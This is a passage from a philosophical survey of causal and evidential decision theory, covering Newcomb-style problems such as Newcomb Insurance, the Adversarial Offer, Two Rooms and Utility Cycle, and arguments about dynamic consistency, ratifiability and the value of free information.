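The earlier self does $10 better by taking both boxes, whichever bet follows. The later self does $30 better by betting on the predictor, whichever boxes she has. Yet both would prefer one box and a bet against the predictor to the result they get. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Spencer thinks both selves choose rationally, and he expects many causalists to agree. He rejects CDT anyway, because this defence fails in another case.

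The numbers form a Prisoner's Dilemma only if the earlier self gives the $50 a probability between 0.45 and 0.55. Below 0.45, she would take one box if she could count on her later self to bet against the predictor. She can't, so she still ends up with the sure loss.

Unlike the players in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, these two selves want the same thing. They disagree only about the contents of the box, because the later self knows which boxes she took. Two colleagues with a common aim would usually defer to the better informed one. But if the earlier self deferred to her later beliefs, she would be following Egan's proposal, which turns CDT into EDT. The conflict therefore comes from how CDT weighs acts, and the comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma will not reassure someone who doubts that CDT weighs them correctly.

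### What the agent controls

Weirich and Schwarz give causalists a reason to accept the principle for single acts and reject the one for sequences. Weirich holds that an agent controls her present options directly but a sequence only indirectly. He evaluates a present option by comparing it with its alternatives, and a sequence by evaluating each choice in it. Schwarz argues that the principle for single acts is attractive because people should make the most of their situation. The table of plans misdescribes the agent's situation because it lists four options, and she never has all four at once. She has to choose the boxes before she can place the bet, and she can't change that choice when she bets.

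His reasoning also removes the appearance of regret. After taking both boxes and betting on the predictor, the causalist may think that she should have taken one box, so that she could now bet against the predictor and be certain to gain $25. But if she had taken one box, she would still have bet on the predictor. Since she now thinks the opaque box probably holds a bill, she believes she would probably have lost $125.

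Schwarz admits that the result is strange. The agent's desires do not change between the stages, and she learns nothing about the world beyond what she could infer from her own choice. Yet she should bet on the predictor if she makes the two choices a minute apart, but not if she makes both in a single move. In that case the table of plans would describe her options correctly, and dominance would rule out both plans that bet on the predictor. Schwarz accepts this difference because she controls both choices only when she makes them in a single move.

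Even if this reply is correct, planning still has a point in most cases. A sophisticated chooser only has to forecast her later choices, not control them. In most decision trees, her first act gives her no evidence about the facts that will determine her payoff. In those trees, if she maximises expected utility and updates by conditionalisation, working backwards leads her to the same moves as the best plan. For example, the woman with the job offer will want to make the choice she planned when next week comes, even though she cannot make it today.

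The reply is a bigger problem for arguments that treat a sure loss over several choices as proof of irrationality. The Dutch book over time and the money pump also consist of steps that nobody controls all at once. A causalist who excuses the $15 loss because each choice was best when the agent made it needs some other reason to criticise the victims of those schemes. She can find one where the victim's beliefs change. The later self in Newcomb Insurance has new evidence, her own choice, whereas the woman with the odd rule about the wind departs from her earlier judgement without evidence to support the change. That answer does not extend to the professor who pays the dean, because his beliefs do not change. Philosophers who hold that what is rational at a given time depends only on the agent's state at that time will welcome this result, but many causalists accept money-pump arguments.

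### Ratifiable acts and stable indecision

The calculation of the loss took the agent's even probabilities for granted. But she knows that the predictor is reliable, so her opinion about the prediction should depend on what she expects to do. If q is her probability of taking one box, Neal's formula gives the prediction of one-boxing a probability of

0.9q + 0.1(1 − q).

As she becomes inclined towards one act, this probability changes, and the other act may start to look better. In *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, Armendt (2019) observes that deliberation can change course even when the only new information comes from the deliberation itself.

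This led some causalists to add a condition to their theory. According to *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced the idea of a ratifiable act, an act that is optimal if chosen. In the original Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable. Someone confident that she will take one box expects to find the million there, so she expects that taking both would give her $1,000 more.

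In Spencer's version of Newcomb Insurance, both ways of taking the boxes are ratifiable for an agent who knows that she will bet on the predictor. If she is sure that she will take both, she gives the $50 a probability of 0.1. Taking one box is then worth 0.1 × 75 − 0.9 × 125 = −105, which is worse than the sure loss of $15 from taking both. If she is sure that she will take one box, she gives the $50 a probability of 0.9, and taking one box is worth 55. Permissive CDT, as Schwarz calls it in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, lets her choose any ratifiable act, so it permits the sure loss. He favours best-equilibrium CDT, which lets her choose only the ratifiable act with the highest expected utility given that she chooses it. Here that act is taking one box, so she avoids the sure loss, although the theory still recommends two-boxing in the original problem.

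It is less clear how she could reach the better choice. In Skyrms's model of deliberation, an agent moves gradually towards whatever currently looks best. Starting from even probabilities, she would move towards two-boxing and the sure loss. Schwarz notes that agents who can leap straight to the best equilibrium generally do better than those who deliberate in Skyrms's way, but he adds that the leap seems to require a change of belief that no evidence supports.

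Sometimes no act is ratifiable. If the traveller between Damascus and Aleppo decides on either city, he expects Death to be there and so prefers the other. Equilibrium versions of CDT then recommend a stable state of indecision, in which no act looks better than remaining undecided. Suppose the traveller values dying at −10 and surviving at 0. If he is evenly undecided and Death cannot foresee how his indecision will end, the traveller has an even chance of surviving. Remaining undecided and going to either city are then each worth −5, so the state is stable.

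If Death can foresee how the indecision will end, remaining undecided is worth −10, yet each city still looks worth −5. No act is ratifiable and no state of indecision is stable, and Schwarz, in *Decision problems without equilibria*, isn't sure what the agent should do. In another of his cases, the requirement leads to an unattractive choice. A traveller can go to Aleppo, Damascus or Homs, and the god Dionysos has probably predicted which. If Dionysos predicted Aleppo or Damascus, he will meet the traveller there and subject him to a mildly unpleasant orgy. If he predicted Homs, he will kill everyone in the other two cities with poison gas. In Homs, another god will torture the traveller savagely. Only going to Homs is ratifiable, because a traveller who is confident of going there expects poison gas in the other cities. Schwarz considers accepting Homs as the rational choice, but also relaxing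 the requirement so that the traveller may choose Aleppo or Damascus.

### Which forms of consistency survive

Schwarz uses Ahmed's original amounts to test whether equilibrium versions of CDT are dynamically consistent. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor predicted one-boxing and nothing otherwise. The bets are the same as in Spencer's version. In a variant, the agent can also toss a fair coin to decide how many boxes to take, and the predictor cannot predict how it will land. The last two rows of the table apply only to this variant and give average payoffs.

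| Plan | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One box, bet on the predictor | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet against the predictor | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet on the predictor | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet against the predictor | $175 | −$25 |
| Coin, bet on the predictor | $75 | −$25 |
| Coin, bet against the predictor | $125 | $25 |

Without the coin, no plan is ratifiable. If the agent settles on a plan to take one box, she expects the $100 to be there, so taking both boxes and betting against the predictor looks best. If she settles on taking both, she expects an empty box, so taking one and betting against the predictor looks best. Schwarz finds that her only stable state is indecision between these two plans, worth $75, as long as the predictor cannot foresee how the indecision will end. But if she makes the choices one at a time, under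 best-equilibrium CDT she should take one box and then bet on the predictor, which is worth about $125.

Neal argues that this instability makes Newcomb Insurance impossible to set up by ordinary means. In the original Newcomb's problem, a predictor could do fairly well by sorting people into categories and looking at how others in each category chose. But in Newcomb Insurance, someone who tries to settle on a whole plan keeps changing her mind, and where she ends up may depend on a stray thought about dinner. To predict her choice more than 75% of the time, the predictor would need to simulate her thoughts in detail. Neal holds that the simulation might then be conscious, so she could not tell whether she was the simulated person, whose choice determines what goes into the box. In that case, taking one box and betting on the predictor is the only ratifiable plan, and she has no reason to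 abandon it halfway. The argument is weaker if the agent makes the choices one at a time. Neal's analysis suggests that a sophisticated chooser can settle on an act, so a predictor who dealt only with such people might not need to simulate them.

With the coin, the only ratifiable plan is to toss it and bet against the predictor. Each prediction is then equally likely, so the plan is worth $75, and no other plan looks better. But an agent who chooses one step at a time by best-equilibrium CDT still takes one box and bets on the predictor. The only choosable plan is therefore not implementable, and she implements a plan that is not choosable, so Schwarz's dynamic consistency fails in both directions.

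She also does better with less control, since choosing step by step is worth $125 and choosing a whole plan only $75. Schwarz says that if she were offered the power to bind her later choice, she should not use it. Whatever the opaque box contains, the best plan does at least as well as the step-by-step choices. Both are worth $125 if the box holds $100, but if it is empty, the plan is worth $25 while the step-by-step choices lose $75. However, an agent who chooses a whole plan finds the box empty half the time, whereas one who chooses step by step can expect to find the $100.

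Permissive CDT avoids this failure, because it also allows her to toss the coin and then bet against the predictor. Schwarz proves that it satisfies Huttegger and Rothfus's condition whenever the agent's desires are stable and she learns nothing relevant between her choices. Best-equilibrium CDT does not, as he shows with an example in which an agent may press one button and then another. If the predictor foresaw that she would press only the first, she gets $15 for pressing neither and $12 for anything else. Otherwise, she gets $10 for pressing both and nothing for anything else. The only ratifiable plan is to press both. She cannot settle on pressing only the first, because she would then expect $15 from pressing neither. But once she has pressed the first button, she can no longer press neither, so stopping there becomes ratifiable. Stopping is worth $12, compared with $10 for pressing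 both, so she abandons her plan.

No version of CDT satisfies the stronger condition that each step of a plan must maximise expected utility if the whole plan does so by the agent's initial beliefs. If she expects to take one box, the plan of taking both and betting against the predictor can look best, but once she has taken both, the bet no longer does. Schwarz therefore asks whether, if a plan maximises expected utility given that the agent follows it, each of its steps does too. He can prove this only with further assumptions, including that she knows what she would do after each possible move.

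Schwarz, in *A plan you shouldn't follow*, shows what can happen without that assumption. An agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to $7. The right door leads to a black box and a white box, and a psychologist has put $10 in whichever box the agent would take. She is sure that she will go left, and thinks that if she went right she would be equally likely to take either box. The plan of going right and taking a particular box is therefore worth $5 to her, whichever box it specifies, so going left is the best plan. But going right is worth $10, because whichever box she took would be the one with the money.

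The philosopher Dmitri Gallow offered a harder case in a comment on Schwarz's proofs. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and can then keep it or pay $60 to exchange it for the next in the circle. A predictor has foreseen which box she will end up with and left it empty, putting $100 in the next box and a bill for $100 in the remaining one. Suppose she has taken A and will keep it with probability x. Keeping it is worth 100x − 100, and exchanging it is worth 100x − 60. Exchanging is $40 better whatever x is, so she pays $60 for B and finds it empty. She would never choose a plan that involves paying, because she could have taken B at the start for nothing, but if she follows CDT she will pay whichever box she takes first. Schwarz replies that she can only be undecided about the first box or pick it at random, so she gets new information when she finds out which one she has taken,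 and his theorems exclude such cases. Gallow had understood this exclusion to cover only unexpected news, and the agent expected all along to learn which box she had taken. Schwarz agrees that it is odd for this information to make such a difference.

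## Paying to avoid one's own next choice

A causalist has an answer to each of the losses described so far. In Newcomb Insurance she made two choices and can defend each, and in Newcomb's problem she took everything the predictor had left her. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for a case where neither answer applies, one in which a causalist makes a single choice and hands over money although she could have walked away without losing anything.

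### Two boxes at a dollar each

In the Adversarial Offer, a seller has two boxes for sale at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy, so if she expected him to buy nothing, both boxes contain $3. The buyer and seller agree that her prediction has a 75% chance of being right.

Any box he buys contains money only if her prediction was wrong. He pays $1 and gets back 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average, a loss of $0.25. An evidentialist therefore buys nothing.

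A causalist does buy. Before he chooses, let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller expected him to buy the first box or the second, and p₀ his probability that she expected him to buy neither. The first box contains $3 with probability p₀ + p₂, and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is ½ or more. Since he can't affect the contents, he values buying that box at

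½ × 3 − 1 = $0.50

or more, and he buys it. Once he has paid, his purchase counts as evidence, and he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty and worth only 75 cents. He could have foreseen this before he paid, but it would not have changed his calculation.

Offering Newcomb's problem to causalists loses money, because they always leave with at least $1,000. But a seller who can predict causalists has a motive to seek them out and make them this offer. The causalist also can't complain of poor opportunities, because at least one of the boxes always contains $3. He can say that the evidentialist wastes an opportunity too, since anyone who buys nothing should conclude that both boxes probably contain $3, but the evidentialist keeps his dollar.

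### Opting out on Monday

So far the causalist loses only on average. The seller could try to make the loss certain by offering, after the sale, to take the box back for a small fee. That might fail, because a buyer who foresees that he will return the box has no reason to buy it. Oesterheld and Conitzer instead put the extra choice before the sale.

The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that he can pay her $0.20 to cancel Tuesday's offer. She has not tried to predict whether he will pay, and he cannot commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

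The buyer knows that if he refuses to pay on Monday, he will buy a box on Tuesday, though he may not know which. On Monday he is forecasting that purchase, not choosing it, so he values it as an onlooker would, at −$0.25, and pays the $0.20 to avoid it. He could have kept the money by refusing on Monday and then buying nothing on Tuesday.

Monday's calculation is sound, and the problem comes from what the buyer expects to do on Tuesday. An evidentialist who somehow knew that he would reason as a causalist on Tuesday would also pay.

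A causalist who buys a binding device before Newcomb's problem can explain why her two choices conflict, because the forecast is made between them and ends her influence over the boxes. An evidentialist who faces transparent boxes can say that once she has looked inside, her choice is no longer evidence of what they contain. In Adversarial Offer, the buyer learns nothing and loses no influence between Monday and Tuesday. The only change is that Tuesday's choice has become his present one. Adversarial Offer is therefore a purer example of an agent in conflict with himself than the purchase of a binding device before Newcomb's problem.

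### Replies to the offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider five ways for a causalist to respond. One is to deny that anyone could predict him well enough, but the seller only needs to do better than chance. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in a box instead of $3. The causalist still values one of the boxes at least 5 cents above its price, and she still makes 5.5 cents per sale on average. People are often this predictable even when it puts them at a disadvantage. One online rock-paper-scissors program had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against human visitors by October 2020, and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its source code, she can predict it perfectly.

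Tossing a coin would make the buyer unpredictable, but CDT never gives him a positive reason to toss one. He is willing to do it only if he values the two boxes equally, and then he might as well follow a fixed rule, such as taking the first box. An extra cent in one box may break the tie. The seller can also watch him and empty both boxes if he tosses a coin. Tossing it would then cause the boxes to be empty, which is a reason against it even under CDT, so he goes back to buying the box he thinks more likely to be full.

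A causalist might instead say that such cases are irrelevant, just as a car's performance underwater is irrelevant to whether it is a good car. This reply is awkward for someone who uses Newcomb's problem to show what is distinctive about CDT, since Adversarial Offer has the same elements. People who design predictable agents will also still want a theory that covers such cases.

He might accept the loss and question whether a Dutch book over time proves anything. Oesterheld and Conitzer grant that philosophers should be careful with arguments from sequences of choices. But they find it odd to accept the Dutch book arguments for expected utility and then reject any that go further. Rejecting arguments from sequences also doesn't remove the problem with the Tuesday offer, because that offer involves only one choice.

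The remaining responses are to repair CDT or to abandon two-boxing, as evidentialists do. One repair is to require that acts be ratifiable, but none of the buyer's three options is. If he is confident that he will buy one box, he expects the money to be in the other, and if he is confident that he will buy neither, he expects money in both.

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, nevertheless defends CDT along these lines. He sees no appeal in the idea that buying a box is right, and thinks it comes from using the probabilities the buyer had before he deliberated. On his version of CDT, the buyer should remain undecided between the boxes. If the seller can't foresee how his indecision will end, whichever box he takes has an even chance of containing $3, so he gains $0.50 on average. He then has no reason to pay on Monday, and he does better than an evidentialist. If she can foresee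 how it will end, no choice and no state of indecision is stable. Schwarz thinks buying nothing is intuitively better than buying in that case, though he could also understand the view that no option is permitted or forbidden. On that view, a buyer who expects to do something foolish on Tuesday may reasonably pay on Monday to prevent it.

This means CDT does not recommend the loss, but only because it gives the buyer no advice when the seller can fully predict him. That is the case a designer of computer programs would most want a theory to handle.

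Another repair, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call policy-CDT, evaluates whole policies from Monday's point of view. Buying nothing is 20 cents better than opting out whatever the seller predicted, so the buyer refuses to pay on Monday. But he still buys a box if Tuesday's offer comes alone. It is also unclear when a policy should begin. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her brain on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If she should follow the policy she would have committed to before her first decision, she should take one box, but only because someone offered her a peppermint. And if the buyer's wife, who shares his beliefs and bank account, decides on Monday whether to pay the $0.20, it isn't clear whether their choices belong to one policy.

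Oesterheld and Conitzer are more hopeful about a buyer who considers several sets of probabilities and judges each option by the set that makes it look worst. He declines both boxes, because the first is probably empty on one set and the second is probably empty on another. In Newcomb's problem he still takes both boxes, because two-boxing is $1,000 better on every set. They conclude that orthodox CDT needs a change at least as large as this one.

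### The Frustrater and the two rooms

The trouble can arise even without a seller who profits from the causalist's mistakes. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells describe a problem in which the agent cannot lose money. She can take an envelope containing $40, or one of two opaque boxes, A and B, which together contain $100. A reliable predictor called the Frustrater has divided the $100 between the boxes to disappoint her.

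| | Foresaw A | Foresaw B | Foresaw the envelope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Take B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

Whatever the agent thinks about the prediction, her causal values for the two boxes add up to 100, so at least one is 50 or more. A causalist therefore never takes the envelope. But people who take a box nearly always find it empty.

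Although Spencer and Wells are two-boxers, they think that the agent facing the Frustrater should take the envelope. They deny that rational people must always maximise causal expected value, and give a more everyday example. A firefighter has worked out the expected value of entering a burning building by each of three doors, but has lost her notes. She remembers that the middle door scored 9 and that one of the others scored 10 and the other 0, but not which. She should take the middle door, although she knows that another door scored higher. A causalist can accept this and still deny that the agent facing the Frustrater should take the envelope, because only the firefighter has forgotten something.

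Spencer therefore looked for an argument that does not rest on intuitions about the envelope. In his problem Two Rooms, an agent can enter Room 1 and receive $35, or enter Room 2 and face the Frustrater, who has already predicted what she would do there.

A causalist knows that in Room 2 she would take a box. If she thinks the Frustrater almost infallible, she expects to leave with almost nothing, so she takes the $35. She would do the same with a less impressive Frustrater. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.4 to the $100 being in A, 0.4 to its being in B and 0.2 to an even split. If all the money is in one box, she has a 20% chance of taking that box. Room 2 is then worth

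0.4 × 20 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 = 26,

which is still less than 35.

Spencer holds that this violates what he calls the Guaranteed Principle. A decision guarantees a sum if the agent knows of some particular option that would yield it, and forces a sum if she knows that every option would yield it. According to the principle, a rational agent always prefers a decision that guarantees one sum to a decision that forces a smaller one. Room 2 guarantees $40 and Room 1 forces $35, so under this principle a rational agent prefers Room 2.

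His argument for the principle begins with a room that contains only the envelope. Anyone would prefer that room to Room 1. Adding the two boxes turns it into Room 2. Having more options never makes a rational agent worse off in her own view, because she can ignore the extra ones, so she should also prefer Room 2 to Room 1. The principle does not apply to people who expect to choose badly. Someone with a brain lesion that makes him take the worst option has good reason to avoid Room 2.

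Spencer does not criticise the causalist for entering Room 1, given what she knows about herself. But the causalist is treating her later self as the man with the lesion treats his, and Spencer thinks this is a fault because a perfectly rational agent never needs protection from her own way of choosing. A causalist who thinks it rational to take a box has to answer that extra options can harm even a rational agent if someone has predicted how she will use them. This position is coherent, but it gives up a principle that causalists have no obvious reason to reject.

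### Why the two-selves defence fails here

Spencer excused the sure loss in Newcomb Insurance because the agent's two selves were in a Prisoner's Dilemma. That excuse does not apply to Two Rooms. Suppose the agent thinks the $100 is equally likely to be in either box. Her earlier and later selves then agree on the value of each combination of moves: $35 for Room 1, $50 for Room 2 followed by a box, and $40 for Room 2 followed by the envelope. She still chooses Room 1, even though both selves value every option in Room 2 more highly.

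She does so because she values the same act in two ways. In the corridor, taking a box is a future event, and she values it by how much money people find when it happens. In Room 2, it is a present option, and she ignores what it indicates about the contents. She could remove the mismatch by using the causal calculation in both places. She would then treat "enter Room 2 and take A" as a single option, worth $50 or more if A is the box she thinks likelier to be full, and would enter Room 2. Spencer rejects this because nobody in the corridor has that option, since all they can choose there is a room.

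In 2022, Gerard Rothfus proposed a plan-based version of CDT, which Solomon (2025) mentions as a possible way out in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*. This version values present and future acts in the same way, and so satisfies the Guaranteed Principle in Two Rooms, but Rothfus also showed that this is not enough to satisfy the principle in every problem. It also has a practical drawback: an agent who enters Room 2 because the boxes look valuable will then open one of them, and will probably leave with nothing instead of $35. Her preferences between the rooms now satisfy the principle, but she still makes the choice in Room 2 that caused the trouble.

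### Risk aversion

Solomon himself replies that people favour the envelope because they dislike risk. He uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which an agent values an option by starting with its worst possible result and adding each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. An expected-utility maximiser uses the probability itself, while a risk-averse agent might use its square, which shrinks small probabilities proportionally more than large ones.

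Suppose that she gives 0.5 to the Frustrater having foreseen the envelope and 0.25 to each box. Taking A gets her at least $50 with probability 0.75 and $100 with probability 0.25, so its value is

50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = 31.25.

Box B is worth the same, and the envelope is worth $40, so she takes the envelope. If she can count on doing so, Room 2 is worth $40 to her, and she enters it.

But she may not be able to count on it. If the Frustrater is 90% reliable and she becomes confident that she will take the envelope, she assigns probability 0.9 to his having predicted the envelope and 0.05 to his having predicted each box. Taking A is now worth 50 × 0.95² + 50 × 0.05², or about 45, so she prefers a box again. Solomon accepts that a risk-averse causalist will not always choose the envelope. He shows that if she keeps revising her probabilities as she deliberates, she ends up indifferent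 between all three options, with a probability of about 0.85 of taking the envelope and 0.07 of taking each box.

He thinks this is close enough to the common intuition about the Frustrater. It is less clear that it is enough for Two Rooms. If those figures are her real chances of choosing each option, she has a 13% chance of leaving Room 2 with nothing. With the same risk-averse weighting, entering is worth only about $30 to her, so she takes the $35 after all. A much more risk-averse agent, who uses the fifth power instead of the square, would still choose the envelope even when confident of choosing it, and would enter.

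Solomon's other option is for causalists to call risk aversion irrational and dismiss the intuition about the envelope too. He admits that this does not help with Two Rooms, because a dislike of risk does not obviously explain why it seems wrong to enter Room 1. So the reply works only for causalists who accept the theory Buchak built to permit Allais's preferences. An agent with those preferences abandons her plans at Raiffa's urn, so the causalist would remove one conflict over time by accepting another.

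### A cycle among three boxes

In both Adversarial Offer and the Frustrater, a choice looks worse as the agent becomes confident of making it. A causalist can suspect that her theory is merely unfinished for such unstable cases. Gallow removes the instability in *Escaping the Cycle*. The exchange of boxes for $60 that he put to Schwarz comes from his problem Utility Cycle, in which the agent takes one of three boxes. The predictor is 80% reliable, and its errors are split evenly between the other two boxes.

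| | Foresaw A | Foresaw B | Foresaw C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take A | $0 | −$100 | $100 |
| Take B | $100 | $0 | −$100 |
| Take C | −$100 | $100 | $0 |

With all three boxes available, her causal values depend on what she expects to do. If her probabilities of taking A, B and C are a, b and c, then A is worth 70(c − b), B is worth 70(a − c) and C is worth 70(b − a).

Now suppose that C is no longer available, so that c is 0 and b is 1 − a. Then

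- A is worth 70a − 70;
- B is worth 70a.

B is $70 better than A whatever she expects to do. By the same reasoning, in a choice between only two boxes, C is $70 better than B, and A is $70 better than C. Her preferences between pairs of boxes are circular, like those of the professor who paid the dean, although the boxes contain only money.

Requiring ratifiable acts does not help, because B remains better than A even to someone confident of taking B. Gallow uses only a principle he calls Minimal CDT, which says that if someone has two options, and one would have the higher causal value whichever she chose, she must take that one. He rejects orthodox CDT, but he and defenders of several rival versions of CDT accept this principle.

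Because her preferences are circular, her choice depends on the order in which she considers the boxes. Suppose she must first take A or leave it, and if she leaves it, choose between B and C. She knows that she would take C over B, so her first decision is in effect between A and C, and she takes A. If she must instead first take or leave B, she knows that if she leaves it, she will take A over C. She prefers B to A, so she takes B.

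In the last version, the agent first decides whether to pay $60. If she pays, she gets the order that leads to B, and if not, the order that leads to A. B is $70 better than A, so she pays. She could have had B for free by refusing to pay, leaving A and then taking B. A box has an 80% chance of being empty and is otherwise equally likely to contain $100 or a bill for $100. The boxes therefore bring her nothing on average, and over many repetitions she loses an average of $60 each time.

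Someone indifferent between any two boxes would be offered the same money as the causalist, but would never pay and would break even. Gallow therefore accepts that the causalist cannot give the usual reply to "Why ain'cha rich?", which is that causalists were offered less.

### What the predictor has to know

The three cases require different things of a predictor. The table shows when a causalist pays, given the amounts above. For Two Rooms, the assumption is that the Frustrater expects her to take one of the boxes.

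| Case | Cost to the causalist | What the predictor must foresee | When she pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial Offer with an opt-out | $0.20 | Which box the buyer would take | Accuracy above 73% |
| Two Rooms | $5 | Which box she would take in Room 2 | Accuracy above 65% |
| Utility Cycle, paying to change the order | $60 | That she will not end up with C | Less than a 13% chance that the predictor foresaw C |

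In Adversarial Offer and Two Rooms, an agent who can't be predicted is safe. If she chooses between the boxes by tossing a coin whose result the Frustrater can't foresee, Room 2 is worth $50 to her and she enters it. Neal has argued that only a simulation of a person's thoughts could reliably foresee an unstable choice, and a causalist could try to extend this argument to both cases. That would be a strong claim about Adversarial Offer, because if the amounts were changed, the seller could profit from any accuracy above 50%.

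Tossing a coin between A and B does not help the agent who pays to change the order, because it does not change q, the probability that the predictor foresaw C. B contains $100 more than A if the predictor foresaw A or B, and $200 less if the predictor foresaw C. B's expected value is therefore higher than A's by 100 − 300q dollars, which is $70 when q is 0.1. This case is the hardest of the three to dismiss as science fiction, because the predictor needs to know only that she is a causalist who thinks ahead. Anyone can work out from this that she will not end up with C.

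In the version where she takes a box and then pays to exchange it, the predictor must also foresee which box she takes first. Schwarz finds that this first choice has no stable solution, so reason does not favour any box. He then supposes that the predictor can't foresee what people do when reason favours no option. In that case all three predictions are equally likely whichever box she holds, and exchanging it is not worth $60. But if she won't exchange it, her first choice does have a stable solution, which is to remain undecided. The supposition therefore undermines itself, so the puzzle requires assuming that the predictor can foresee even an arbitrary pick.

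Gallow builds such strength into his problem by stipulating that the predictor is 80% reliable however the agent's deliberation goes. Neal's definition of Newcomb's problem similarly requires that nothing the agent notices while deliberating should change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy. An agent who has changed her mind six times may reasonably doubt that this condition still holds for her.

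### Gallow's defence

Gallow does not think that these payments refute causalism. He first defends causalists against the charge that they break the rule that adding an irrelevant option cannot make a forbidden choice permissible. In a well-known story, the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser orders steak rather than chicken, hears that there is also fish, and changes his order to chicken. Causalists seem to break the rule in the same way. Each of the three boxes is forbidden when a certain other box is the only alternative, so if any box is permissible when all three are available, adding an option has made it permissible.

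Some added options are relevant, however. A guest who wants to impress his boss may choose soda if she offers soda or beer, but beer if she also offers whiskey, because the whiskey changes the impression a beer would make. Gallow argues that C is relevant to the choice between A and B in a different way. The agent prefers A to C and C to B, so adding C gives her a new reason to prefer A to B. Gallow proposes that a decision is part of a larger one only if two conditions hold. Corresponding options must have the same payoffs and the same probabilities given each choice, and the added options must not create a cycle with the original ones. By this test, choosing between A and B is not part of choosing among A, B and C, so the rule about menus does not apply.

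He also considers requiring the agent's probabilities of choosing A and B to be the same in both decisions, but finds that this would make the rule trivial. Adding an option she might take always changes those probabilities, so the rule would almost never apply. Requiring the predictions to have the same probabilities in both decisions would also be strange, because those probabilities change as she deliberates, so thinking about her decision would turn it into a different one.

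Gallow's test keeps the rule from being trivial, and he shows that his own version of CDT then never violates it. Orthodox CDT still violates it in some cases. Suppose an 80% reliable predictor has predicted which of two boxes an agent will take. If it predicted F, box F contains $50 and box G is empty. If it predicted G, F is empty and G contains $60. An agent who starts out equally likely to take either box values F at $25 and G at $30. Now suppose there is also a second box identical to F. If she is equally likely to take each of the three, her probability that the predictor expected her to take one of the identical boxes is 0.6, so the value of F rises to $30 and that of G falls to $24. Adding a duplicate of F has made F the better choice, and no cycle explains the change.

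The test has less force against the payments themselves. The whiskey changes what the guest would get by ordering a beer, but C changes neither the contents of A and B nor what choosing either of them indicates about the prediction. One must already trust the preferences that form the cycle to accept that C is relevant, but a critic of CDT takes the cycle as a reason not to trust them.

Gallow grants that no theory of menus will get the $60 back. He defends the payment as a tragedy of the commons within one person. Herders who each add one more animal to a shared pasture can ruin it even though each acts rationally, and a person's successive selves can ruin that person in the same way if they can't bind one another. This defense is close to what Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne said about Eve, and anyone who rejects the Binding Principle will have doubts about it.

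Schwarz has a different objection. Herders ruin the pasture because each cares about his own animals, and there would be no tragedy if they all cared only about the total. The agent's selves care only about her total, so Schwarz thinks something else must explain her loss. He compares the loss to Newcomb's problem. In the version with exchanges, the predictor foresees that a causalist will exchange her first box, and so has put the $100 bill in that box and nothing in the next. An evidentialist's first box is empty and the next contains $100, but she declines to exchange. Each would be $40 better off exchanging than keeping the box she holds.

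Schwarz also denies that the causalist changes her mind. If she could decide about the exchange before picking a box, she should decide then to make it, because the predictor has already foreseen whether she will. This answers the charge that she is inconsistent better than the charge that she wastes money. Schwarz concedes that, strictly speaking, causalists start with options no worse than anyone else's, since the three boxes contain the same three amounts. They are at a disadvantage only because of where the money is, and the predictor put it there because it foresaw a payment that a less sophisticated person would not make.

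Gallow acknowledges that causalists who accept his defence must be much more careful with Dutch book arguments over time. They must also give up one of their best arguments against evidentialists, which is that in a problem by Wells, evidentialists end up predictably poorer than causalists after a series of choices. Gallow adds that the dispute over plans is separate from the dispute over causation. Causalists and evidentialists could both hold that a rational agent forms the best plan at the start and keeps to it, and then neither would lose money in this way.

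## Paying to avoid free information

Evidentialists keep their money in most of the cases where causalists lose it, but they will pay to avoid free information, which seems just as odd. In a version of Newcomb's problem that Wells calls Viewcomb, the agent can either look inside the opaque box for free before she chooses or pay a fee to choose without looking. The predictor is 90% reliable and has predicted only whether she will take one box or two.

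A causalist looks and then takes both boxes, as she would have done anyway. An evidentialist who looks will also take both, as she does when both boxes are transparent, because once she knows the contents, her choice is no longer evidence about them. But before she looks, she regards taking both boxes as a sign that the opaque box is empty. If she looks, she will take both, which she values at $101,000. If she doesn't look, she will take only the opaque box, which she values at $900,000. She will therefore pay up to $799,000 to keep the box closed.

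A causalist would pay the same amount for the device that binds her to one-boxing, but she pays before the prediction is made, to influence it. The evidentialist pays after the predictor has filled the box, when nothing she does can change its contents.

### Good's theorem

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence cannot be expected to make a decision worse. Wells, in *Evidence and Rationalization*, gives a simple case where free evidence improves a decision. One of two boxes contains $100, and you are 75% confident that it is box A. Taking A at once has an expected value of $75. If you look inside A first, you will know where the money is and get $100.

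For the general argument, write e for each thing you might learn. The value of an act a now is the average of its values after each e:

U(a) = Σ P(e) × U(a given e).

If you look first, you can choose the best act for each e, so looking is worth

Σ P(e) × (the highest U(a given e)).

The expected value of choosing after you learn the information cannot be less than that of the best act now, because you could still choose that act whatever you learned. It is greater if something you might learn would make another act better.

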